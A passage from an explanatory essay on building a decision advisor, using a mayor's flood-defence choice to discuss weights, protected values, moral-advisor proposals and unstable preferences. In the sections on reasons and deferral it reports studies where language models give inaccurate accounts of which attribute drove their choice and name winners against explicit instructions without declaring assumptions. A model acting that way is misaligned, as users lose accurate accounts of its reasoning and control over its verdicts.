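4. Show her what the commitment costs. With it, the advice is Pumps and 2,000 flooded homes. Without it, the advice is Wall and 200. She can keep the commitment or restate it, and the advisor raises it again only if the facts change.

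Even this procedure may weaken some commitments, because asking for counterexamples was enough to change answers in the experiments. Most people who changed their answers seem to have done so because they had thought of a counterexample. When people thought of one, 40 per cent of their absolute answers became conditional, compared with 5 per cent when they could not. But the people who found counterexamples may have been less committed from the start.

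The order of the questions also matters. Participants accepted harmful policies about twice as often when they rated specific risks before saying whether any risk was acceptable. The advisor should therefore let the mayor state her principle before it asks her about specific risks.

The advisor should also ask about risk, because a promise that nobody will ever have to move, taken literally, would rule out every plan. Even the pumps might fail. The mayor could limit the promise to relocations the city orders, or set the highest chance of relocation she would accept. Baron and Leshner note that a policy applied many times turns a small probability into a predictable number of cases, so a risk that looks negligible for one street may not be for the whole coast.

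### When commitments conflict or exclude every plan

Suppose the mayor also promises that no more than 500 homes will flood in any decade. No plan keeps both promises, as the last row of the table shows. Software that must always return an answer might turn each promise into a large penalty and pick the plan with the lowest total. It would then be trading off evicted families against flooded homes at a rate the mayor never chose, even though she made the promises to avoid such a tradeoff.

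Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being the American president and to choose between cuts to pairs of government programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. When both programmes were protected values, participants in 66 per cent of cases did not think it immoral to cut either one to spare the other. In 7 per cent of cases, they thought both cuts would be wrong. They said that such choices can always be avoided in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary values. Baron and Leshner suspect that this answer is wishful thinking but accept that the participants might be right.

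The advisor should therefore first check whether the conflict is avoidable. The 100 households in the way of the wall might accept a generous offer to move, and if the mayor's promise covers only eviction, the mayor could then build the wall and keep both promises. An engineer might also find a different route for the wall.

If the advisor finds no plan that meets both commitments, it can show how far each plan falls short. The wall moves 100 households, Retreat moves 800, and the pumps leave 1,500 more homes flooded than the limit allows. Retreat and the wall both keep the flood limit and break the relocation promise, but Retreat moves more households, so the choice is between the wall and the pumps. The mayor can then decide which promise comes first, which is a proper use of strict priority. The advisor recommends the wall if she puts the flood limit first and the pumps if she puts the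 relocation promise first. If she won't rank them, the advisor should report that no plan meets both commitments and make no recommendation.

### The artificial moral advisor

Philosophers have proposed software that would do this for moral choices in general. The best-known proposal is Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). It builds on the work of Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how an *ideal observer* would react to them. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, has no personal stake or passions, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal person.

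Their artificial moral advisor would also be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would have no moral views of its own. The user enters her principles, values and goals, or the software asks what she thinks is right in various situations and works out rules from her answers. It then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they comply. Someone who cares about animal welfare might ask it to recommend a restaurant, and someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that requires could choose a version set up by Catholic experts. Its recommendations take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x", like the conditional advice that Schurz and Carrier want from scientists. Whatever the user's principles, however, basic "moral filters" chosen by experts would stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal.

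Giubilini and Savulescu claim that such an advisor would respect and even enhance the user's autonomy. People often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information or because their emotions mislead them, and the advisor would help them act on principles they already hold. Users could still reject the advice. If the advisor told a committed utilitarian to give half her income to charity, she might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she was not a utilitarian.

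Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that the design assumes fixed values. People's moral priorities vary with circumstances and experience, and someone may act on advice based on her old priorities before noticing that they have changed. Liu and colleagues add that people are never free of bias, so there is no moment when they can enter their "true" values.

Giubilini and Savulescu have since accepted much of this criticism. With three co-authors, they wrote in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) that earlier proposals, including their own, treat personal morality as static. They now propose *iSAGE*, a language model trained on a person's writings and records that would track the person's values as they change. In their example, Alex cares about her family but has a demanding new job, and the system detects from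 her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often.

The system is hypothetical, and inferring commitments from behaviour is risky. Alex may be overworked and unhappy about it but care no less about her family. Baron and Leshner point out that people who learn they have violated a value may regret the action and keep the value. If the mayor once cleared a street for a new road, that doesn't show that she doesn't mean her promise to the harbour district. Giubilini and colleagues would have the system explain its inference and let Alex accept or reject it. This helps, but they admit that the system might still leave users unsure of themselves or become a self-fulfilling prophecy. For single decisions, the simpler answer to the static-values objection is to ask the mayor again each time. Her answer may still depend on the day, but it will be current.

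Liu and colleagues' second objection is that principles conflict and have exceptions. A rule against racial discrimination may clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and a rule against violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that killing or stealing is very rarely justified, and that a user who knows the software can't help in such cases is no worse off than without it. This is a fair defence of the filters, but it doesn't cover conflicts among the user's own principles, which Liu and colleagues say arise every day. Giubilini and Savulescu would let the user give her principles relative weights, but if she refuses to weigh a commitment, the advisor would have to leave the conflict for her to resolve.

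### Deferring to the advisor or arguing with it

The remaining objection applies even if the advisor has the user's values exactly right. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, warn that such a system may lead people to adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, illustrate the worry with a friend who can either tell you that it is raining or point to the window so that you can see for yourself. Someone who only ever takes an advisor's word on moral questions may lose the ability to judge them without the advisor, much as constant use of satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction.

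In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a different kind of advisor, which questions the user about her reasons and tests them for factual accuracy, logic and ethical rigour, but leaves the verdict to her. The mayor might have to explain to it why she made her promise, whether the promise also protects families outside the harbour district, and what she would say to the owners of the 1,800 homes that the wall would have kept dry. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara argues that AI must strengthen people's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves if it is to do more for their morality than human teaching can.

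Landes and colleagues prefer this design, partly because a good question can help even if it comes from an unreliable source. They imagine a biologist whose colleague jokes that she got her statistics wrong. She checks and finds that she did, although he didn't know it. Similarly, a language model would not need sound moral judgment to ask useful questions.

Giubilini and colleagues, who defend the artificial moral advisor, argue that the Socratic assistant's emphasis on logical argument may leave too little room for emotion in moral thinking, and that it relies on people knowing their own values by introspection. Questions can also sway people. Baron and Leshner gave their participants no verdict, but when they asked for counterexamples to absolute answers, participants gave up more than a quarter of those answers. A Socratic advisor that kept questioning the mayor's promise could weaken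 the mayor's commitment to it more than an advisor that simply disagreed with it.

Landes and colleagues judge an advisor by whether it gives people better moral motives, while Giubilini and Savulescu mainly want it to help people act on the standards they already have. The mayor needs a decision before the next flood season, and a conversation that only made her more thoughtful would not give her one. She also has to rely on others for part of the answer, because she cannot work out for herself how many homes a wall would protect. Landes and colleagues accept that taking someone's word lets us learn things we could never check.

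An advisor that asks first can use both approaches. It can supply the forecasts, the arithmetic and the reason for each exclusion, such as "Wall is out because it moves 100 households". This answers part of the objection about inadequate reasons, since the mayor can see which of her commitments produced the advice. But she may not look closely. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted flawed recommendations more often after answering questions about their preferences. The advisor could therefore ask Socratic questions only about the commitment that decides the outcome, and have the mayor explain in her own words why keeping her promise is worth 1,800 more flooded homes a decade. If she can explain it, the advisor should recommend the pumps.

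## From stated weights to ranked options

If none of the mayor's commitments settles the choice, the advisor uses her weights, which it can apply in two ways. Ordinary software can multiply each plan's values by the weights and add up the results, as in the flood-plan calculations so far. Or the advisor can describe the plans and the weights to a language model and ask which plan fits best. This second method is easier to build and can include considerations that nobody has put into numbers, but with it the weights may not have the effect the mayor intended.

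### Calculating the scores or asking the model

*HugSelect* (2026) describes a tool that helps people choose an AI model. It turns a request into criteria such as licence and file format, and gives each one a weight (0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15 in the paper's example). It then converts the facts about each model to a scale from 0 to 1 and ranks the models by weighted sum. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same ranking, and every change in a weight has a known effect.

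An instruction to a language model has no such fixed effect. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared natural phrasings of the same request to emphasise a value, and the strength of the effect varied by a factor of two. For social justice, the measured effect ran from 8 to about 43 per cent. The instructions also raised the emphasis on values they didn't mention. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers steered a model towards and away from five values at once, strongly or weakly. The values it was strongly steered towards dominated the output, while the weaker ones faded. A value with a low weight, such as 0.2 on relocation, could easily fade in the same way. However, both tests measured how strongly values came through in a model's output, which is a different task from choosing between flood plans.

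In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models, including GPT-5, four simplified diagnosis tasks, such as spotting diabetes or the cause of a child's fever. Each model estimated the probability of illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the two answers, the researchers worked out how heavily the model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, someone who thinks a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness once its probability passes 10 per cent, because 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. A model that waits until 30 per cent is acting as if a missed illness were only about 2.3 times as bad.

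The researchers then told the models which costs to use, but all of them struggled to adopt those costs and to describe the costs that their own decisions implied. A few lines of code could have applied the user's ratio to the model's own probabilities without error. This suggests that the model should help with the estimates and ordinary software should do the weighing.

Training can build in a preference more reliably than a prompt can. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) gave a small Llama model a target level of risk aversion in investment choices. With a target of 0.0045, researchers estimated a level of 0.00456 from the model's choices afterwards. But an advisor can't retrain a model every time a mayor changes her mind about the budget. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which studies models that grade other models'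 answers, describes an easier method. The researchers changed how much each of a model's separate attribute judgments counted. Fine-tuning and written grading instructions could also change the verdicts, but they did not set the weights directly.

### Following assigned values in triage and insurance

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built an early test from 62 medical triage scenarios that cognitive scientists wrote for it. Each scenario tests one of six attributes: fairness, utilitarianism, risk aversion, sticking to protocol, continuing to treat current patients, and *moral desert* (favouring patients who behaved well). The researchers instructed a model to decide like someone who is high or low on the attribute, and counted its answer as correct if it had the matching label. A model that ignores the instruction will be correct about half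 the time.

They also tried a voting method in which the model answered five times under the target instruction and five times under its opposite, and each vote under the opposite instruction counted against the answer it chose. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) later ran newer models on the same scenarios, with the instruction but without the voting. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over high and low targets.

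| Test | Model | Instruction only | With ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Falcon 7B | 48 | 48 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 62 | 75 |
| | Mistral 7B | 69 | 83 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 78 | 85 |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | – |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | – |
| | Mistral 7B (newer version) | 75 | – |
| | Qwen 2.5 32B | 75 | – |

The 2024 models are long out of date, but the later and mostly larger ones did no better with the instruction alone than Llama 2 13B had. Results also varied by attribute. On risk aversion, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 per cent, the same as with no instruction, while Qwen scored 87.5. Kaleido had the best result in the later test, 83 per cent. It rates how relevant an attribute is to each choice and whether the choice supports it, which is closer to scoring options than to following an instruction. Small differences mean little because the protocol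 focus attribute has only three scenarios, so a single answer can move its score by 17 points.

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the scoring explicit by having a language model list the relevant attributes, give them weights and scores, and pick the option with the highest total. They also revised the triage set and enlarged it to 200 cases, partly because the original contained frequent "alignment errors". GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69 per cent with majority voting to 79 per cent with explicit scoring, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely improved.

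Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came on the low targets, where accuracy rose from 49.5 to 68 per cent. On the high targets it rose only from 89 to 90.5 per cent. Models seem to follow an assigned value easily when they already lean that way, but this may not help a mayor whose priorities are unusual. In *DecisionFlow*, the model also supplied the weights, so the result supports breaking a decision into steps but doesn't show that a model will follow weights it is given.

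The triage tests use one attribute at a time, and only at its extremes. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, included a middle level. They invented three insurance buyers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, and asked which of four plans each would choose in 1,000 test cases. The classical method learned from 5,000 labelled cases. It estimated a risk tolerance for each plan from similar past choices, then picked the plan whose estimate was closest to the buyer's risk tolerance. The language models got a written description of the buyer and no examples.

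Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 0.892 for the classical method, 0.895 for GPT-5 and 0.892 for GPT-4. But the language models were near perfect for the two extreme buyers and less accurate for the moderate one, where the classical method did better. Mainali and colleagues point out that it is hard to describe a moderate buyer in words without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes, whereas a program can take 0.4 or 0.6 as its target. The correct answers came from a neural network fitted to earlier labels, so the study is weak evidence about real buyers. Still, the mayor's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the kind of moderate preference that the language models handled worst.

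### Whether a model's reasons match its weights

A mayor who lets a model choose will want to know why it made that choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, checked whether the reasons models give for their choices are accurate. Four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two software packages. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and the models also named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum to each model's choices. It predicted 80.4 per cent of further choices, about as well as the heart-transplant study's weights predicted people's choices.

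The attribute a model named matched the one with the most influence in the fitted sum only 61.0 per cent of the time. Many mismatches were close calls, occurring in 42 per cent of cases where the top two attributes were nearly level and 11 per cent where one was clearly ahead. To test which attribute better explained the model's choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatched cases and deleted one attribute from the description. Deleting the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. The stated reasons were unreliable but not random, since the models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the thickness of a label's border.

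In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked language models to state the weights behind their own choices. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made with random weights, which were left out of the training data, across 100 kinds of decision such as buying a flat. When the models were then asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, their answers correlated with the weights they were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The untrained versions scored close to zero, so common sense alone couldn't have produced the answers.

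Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. For preferences that the researchers had not instilled, the correlations rose from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. These results are encouraging for researchers who want to understand models, but the reports aren't precise enough for the mayor. With a correlation of 0.75, a model could easily report a flooding weight of 0.5 while using 0.4, a difference large enough to change its advice from the wall to the pumps.

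If software does the arithmetic, the calculation also serves as the explanation. With the mayor's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the wall scores 0.175 higher than the pumps because it gains 0.5 on flooding and loses 0.3 on cost and 0.025 on relocation. A language model can put this into readable prose, and the software can check that the numbers are right.

### How far the weights can move

The mayor may not be sure that flooding should have a weight of 0.5. *Sensitivity analysis* changes an input to the calculation and checks whether the answer changes. If the relocation weight is held at 0.2, the wall stays ahead until the flooding weight drops to 0.4125, which corresponds to the break-even rate of about $237,000 per home. Her flooding weight could therefore be almost 0.09 too high without affecting the advice.

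The forecasts need the same check. Suppose the engineers are too optimistic and the wall lets more than 200 homes flood each decade. With the mayor's original weights and the same scales, Retreat overtakes the wall at 490 homes. If the engineers can't rule out 490, she should worry about their forecast at least as much as about her weights.

An advisor can also test many sets of weights at once. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a comparison of methods for altering a language model's behaviour, combined several side effects into one score and drew a million random sets of weights to see whether its conclusion depended on them. When every set was equally likely, the conclusion held in 99.83 per cent of draws for one of the models. It was less robust when the draws put most of the weight on a few measures.

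The same test is much less decisive for the flood plan. If every set of weights is equally likely, Pumps comes first in 53 per cent of them, Wall in 39 per cent and Retreat in 8 per cent. This doesn't make Pumps the best plan for the city, because the draws include weights that nobody holds, such as those that count only cost. A range of weights that comes from the mayor herself is more useful.

### Choosing a rule for a range

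Suppose the mayor says that sparing one home from flooding each decade is worth between $173,000 and $489,000. If her relocation weight is 0.2, her flooding weight is between 0.35 and 0.55, a range that includes the break-even point.

| Plan | Score at 0.35 | Score at 0.55 | Average score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.525 | 0.725 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Retreat | 0.536 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.114 |
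| Pumps | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.275 |

A plan's regret is how far it scores below the best plan. The wall's regret is greatest at 0.35, where it scores 0.125 less than the pumps. The pumps' regret is greatest at 0.55, where they score 0.275 less than the wall. Retreat never scores more than 0.114 below the best plan.

The *minimax regret* rule, which minimises the maximum regret, therefore picks Retreat, although Retreat is not the best plan at any weight in the range. The advisor would be telling the city to move 800 households even though another plan, which it cannot identify, would suit the mayor better whatever her true weights are. This can still be reasonable for someone who above all wants to avoid a large mistake, and who may prefer a plan that is always somewhat wrong to one that might be badly wrong. Someone who wants the best result on average would build the wall, which has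 the highest average score and is the best plan over about 69 per cent of the range.

Minimax regret is also sensitive to the ends of the mayor's range, which are probably the numbers she has thought about least. If she raises the bottom from $173,000 to $182,000, the wall's maximum regret falls to 0.105 and Retreat's to 0.111, so the advice switches to the wall. The advice also depends on plans that nobody chooses. The advisor preferred Retreat to the wall because the pumps were an option. If the pumps drop out and the scales stay the same, the wall's maximum regret is only 0.011, and the wall wins easily.

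Averaging avoids both problems, but it assumes that every weight in the range is equally likely, which the mayor never said. Other ways of combining the values also rest on assumptions. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) treats the choice of method as central to the final recommendation, and Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, applied eight methods to one example and found that the rankings varied. A method that multiplies values instead of adding them would give all three flood plans a score of zero, because each is the worst on at least one criterion.

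Deciding how much to fear a large mistake is a value judgment, like setting the weights, so the mayor should choose the rule. It would help to ask her before she sees which plan each rule leads to, because otherwise she could choose the rule that leads to the wall.

### When the advisor should leave the choice open

The advisor can also decline to pick. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a strict test under which one option beats another only if it scores higher with every set of weights the person allows. If neither option does, the advisor defers. Across the mayor's range of weights, the wall scores anywhere from 0.125 below the pumps to 0.275 above them, so the test supports neither plan.

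Applying the test pair by pair doesn't remove Retreat either, because Retreat beats the wall when the flooding weight is below 0.368 and beats the pumps when it is above 0.432. The advisor has to compare all three plans at once to see that Retreat never comes first. It can then tell the mayor that the choice is between the wall and the pumps, and ask which side of the break-even rate she is on.

This is more useful than a bare refusal, but deferring leaves the city with its current defences until the mayor decides, and nobody has scored those against the three plans.

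### Verdicts that the criteria do not support

Language models often fail to defer when they should. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for cases where a model names a winner although the stated criteria don't determine one, and doesn't declare the extra assumption it would need. They tested models on pairs of answers to simple tasks, where each answer passed or failed each of five criteria, such as correctness and brevity. They told the models not to invent weights or choose the answer that won on most criteria, and to report the comparison as undetermined if each answer passed a criterion the other failed.

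Six models without extended reasoning received the exact pass-or-fail results. All six were correct on every easy case, where one answer was at least as good on every criterion or the two were equal. But they named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts. Swapping the order of the answers filtered out choices that depended only on which came first. All 577 remaining choices favoured the answer that did better on the majority of criteria, a rule the instructions had banned.

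For the flood plan, that rule would recommend the pumps, which beat both other plans on cost and relocation and lose only on flooding. A mayor who named her three criteria but gave no weights would receive a confident answer in which 1,800 extra flooded homes a decade count as one lost point out of three.

Reasoning mostly fixed this when the models had exact results and an explicit rule. Three reasoning models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. A more advanced model, GPT-6.1-sol, then read the answers themselves. Under the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of 400 conflicts. When the instructions didn't mention trade-offs, it named one in 176, and in 119 of those it gave no assumption that would justify the choice. The answer format changed along with the instructions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. An advisor should still explicitly tell its model to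 leave conflicts open, since this takes almost no effort.

The rule can't correct bad inputs. On pairs where four human raters agreed that there was a conflict, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases under the explicit rule, because its own ratings of the answers contained no conflict. Pan and colleagues also applied the strict rule without any model, using people's ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The rule contradicted a rater's overall verdict in 16 of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own scores, and in 780 when it used the average scores of the other raters.

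An advisor can do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong advice when it uses somebody else's scores. Engineers can count flooded homes for the mayor, but scoring a criterion such as "disruption to the harbour district" requires judgment, so she should check those scores as carefully as her weights.

#### What a partial trade-off adds

The mayor may be willing to describe her weights without giving exact numbers, for example by saying that no criterion should count more than twice as much as another. Pan and colleagues tested how much such statements help, using 30,425 comparisons in which people had judged two AI systems on four criteria and named an overall winner. Without any trade-offs, the strict rule could decide 78.0 per cent of the comparisons. Limiting each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 raised this to 80.5 per cent, or 756 more comparisons.

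The extra decisions were less reliable, contradicting people's overall verdicts 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for the decisions that needed no trade-off. In a smaller test, the researchers inferred the limits from up to four earlier choices by each of 80 raters. This added 110 decisions, and 16 of the 106 that could be checked were wrong. For two raters, no set of weights fitted all the answers, so a weighted sum can't represent their choices.

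The gain in coverage was small partly because most comparisons already had a clear winner. No flood plan is at least as good as the others on everything, so the strict rule can't pick one until the mayor states a trade-off, and even a rough one could be enough. Given the error rates, the advisor should mark any recommendation that depends on such a statement and ask her whether it looks right.

### What to show the mayor

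Pan and colleagues recommend logging every added assumption before recalculating. For the mayor, the log could fit on one page next to the recommendation:

| Item | Flood plan | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Wall 0.675, Retreat 0.594, Pumps 0.500 | The mayor set the weights, and the engineers made the forecasts |
| Weights at which the answer changes | Pumps wins if sparing a home is worth less than $237,000 | Nobody, since it follows from the forecasts and the relocation weight |
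| Forecast at which the answer changes | Retreat wins if the wall lets more than 490 homes flood | Nobody, since it follows from the weights and the other forecasts |
| Rule for a single set of weights | Highest weighted sum | The mayor or the developer |
| Rule for a range of weights | Average score gives Wall, minimax regret gives Retreat | The mayor or the developer |

The advisor should show the mayor her weights in plain language that she can correct. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a system that infers people's preferences from their choices and describes them in words that people can edit. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the edits made the system's predictions of further choices more accurate. The mayor might see "you would spend about $370,000 to spare one home from flooding each decade", with a box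 where she can enter a different figure.

The last column matters most when the mayor has given only a range. If the developer made minimax regret the default and the mayor never saw the alternatives, the recommendation to move 800 households would depend on the developer's attitude to large mistakes, even though every weight in the calculation was hers.

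## Why stated preferences shift

The log records the weights as the mayor's, but she might give different ones next week even if nobody tries to influence her. A shift of one tenth can change the advice, so before recalculating, the advisor needs to determine whether she made a mistake, changed her mind or never had a settled view.

### Preferences formed while answering

The mayor may have no figure in mind for a flooded home until someone asks her for one. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) traces the idea of constructed preferences partly to studies in which people gave systematically different answers to equivalent versions of the same question. Theories of rational choice rule this out because they assume *procedure invariance*, meaning that the way people are asked does not affect how they rank the options.

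An earlier report, *Measuring Labile Values* ("labile" means liable to change), explained how this affects interviews. If someone's values are poorly formed, the interviewer's procedure may do much to shape them, although analysts usually assume that people know what they want and only need help getting it. The procedure can add random error, push the answers consistently in one direction or make them too extreme.

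In his 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on how much people already know about their own values. At one end, people have a ready answer to any question about their values if the interviewer asks it clearly. At the other, they have settled preferences only on familiar matters, plus a few basic values from which they must work out everything else. The mayor has argued about budgets for years and probably knows what a tax rise is worth to her, but she has never had to put a price on a flooded home.

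Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, similarly argue that people can easily put a price on groceries because they buy them every week. Appliances, cars and houses are harder to price, and people may have no price in mind for clean air or wilderness, however strongly they feel about them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that people who design value surveys should see themselves as architects building "a defensible expression of value", not archaeologists uncovering one.

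Training with numbers does not seem to help. In *The loss-bet paradox*, Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018) found in four studies, two of them with accountants and actuaries, that highly numerate people were more likely than others to rate a numerically inferior bet as the better one. So the mayor could not solve the problem by having her finance director answer the questions.

### A preference reversal

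The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, compared bets such as these:

- Bet P: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- Bet $: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

Bet P and Bet $ pay almost the same on average. Bet P is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95, and Bet $ is worth 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. Yet people who chose Bet P over Bet $ often put a higher price on Bet $.

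Suppose someone prefers Bet P but values it at $3.50 and values Bet $ at $5. A trader could sell her Bet $ for $5, let her swap it for Bet P, which she prefers, and then buy Bet P from her for $3.50. She would end up with no bet and $1.50 less, although she had agreed to every step.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation resembles anchoring. People who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the $16 prize dominates the price. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the researchers designed the bets to produce a reversal in this direction. Loomes and Pogrebna call the pattern an "unsettling regularity" and credit Grether and Plott with bringing it to economists' attention in 1979.

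Reversals also occur with public goods. Gregory and colleagues describe experiments by Irwin and others that compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods, such as a better camera. People said they would pay more for the consumer goods, but they tended to pick better air quality when asked to choose between the two.

The mayor could reverse her preference in the same way. If the advisor asks her to choose between the wall and the pumps, she may pick the wall because keeping people dry matters most to her. If it asks what the city should pay to spare one home from flooding each decade, she may think about the budget and say $150,000. That is below the break-even rate of $237,000, so the advisor would recommend the pumps. An advisor that asked only one of these questions would miss the conflict.

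### Whether stable values lie underneath

The mayor may still have stable values but report them badly, because the questions are strange or require a kind of answer she isn't used to giving. Many economists who use value surveys take this view and argue that a careful enough survey gives valid results.

An experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Gregory and colleagues retell, supports part of this claim. Participants judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society by comparing it with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The two groups' average ratings followed nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94. Both groups rated deaths from smoking and alcohol as least serious and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents as most serious.

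But the groups also gave almost the same multiples, although their standards differed a hundredfold. One group valued an alcohol-related death at 0.91 times its standard, or $910,000, and the other at 0.89 times its standard, or $8,900. The participants seem to have had firm views about which deaths were worse but no view about what any of them was worth in dollars.

Other studies in the same review compared methods of valuing the same environmental good and found that they agreed to within about 50 per cent. This is respectable for a survey but too imprecise for the mayor, because 50 per cent either side of $370,000 is a range from $185,000 to $555,000, which includes the break-even rate.

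The two views differ on what happens when an interviewer averages many answers. If people have a stable value and report it with errors, the average should settle on that value, whatever the method. If each method consistently produces its own answer, as with the bets, more answers from one method only make the interviewer surer of that method's answer. The evidence so far fits a position between Fischhoff's extremes, in which people's sense of what matters more is fairly steady but their exchange rates shift. The choice between the wall and the pumps depends on an exchange rate.

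### The same patients, asked again

Reversals come from changing the question, but two studies of kidney allocation asked the same question on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

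In the larger of the two experiments, the researchers analysed the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. They measured *response stability*, the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a pair, which can't fall below 50 per cent. Stability was 99 per cent or more for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent for three that divided people. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

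Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, the average, will contradict herself in about 24 per cent of cases if an advisor asks her twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own weights, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's answers. Choices were least stable when the scores were nearly equal. Haste does not explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Mouse slips do not explain them either, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

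This is a problem for adaptive elicitation because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, people waver on the hard cases, which are the most informative about where they draw the line. The mayor's answer to the break-even question is close to random if she would pay about $240,000 to spare a home, but it will be the same every day if she would pay $3m.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. Simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule without error reached 88.6 per cent, which leaves about nine points to explain. Even so, it is surprising that a person's models from different days agreed only slightly more often than models of two strangers.

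Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair of patients involved more trade-offs. In one hard case, one patient had waited two years longer and had no criminal record, while the other had two more children and stood to gain five more years of life.

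People who considered more of the patients' details were less stable, which is discouraging because an advisor would want a mayor to consider everything relevant. The researchers split the 404 participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to each session. On both measures, 147 participants were in the stable half and 153 were in the unstable half. The stable group started with simple rules and relied increasingly on their most important factor, while the unstable group used many factors and shifted their weights from session to session.

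Software trained on people's answers made more errors with the unstable group. The gap was 16 percentage points for models trained on each person separately and 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone together, though GPT-2 did worse than the individual models for every group. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

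Both studies used members of the public with nothing at stake, and the 404 were the minority who stayed in the study out of the 1,227 who had passed the attention checks. Doctors' or patients' preferences might be steadier. But two weeks is short compared with the years it takes to plan a sea wall, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

### Changing one's mind while explaining

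These numbers show that people's answers changed, but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about similar cases and asked for their reasons. While explaining their views, four changed their minds about whether some fact about the patients mattered. Two reconsidered whether having dependents should count. Another had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then found himself using it in a comparison as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

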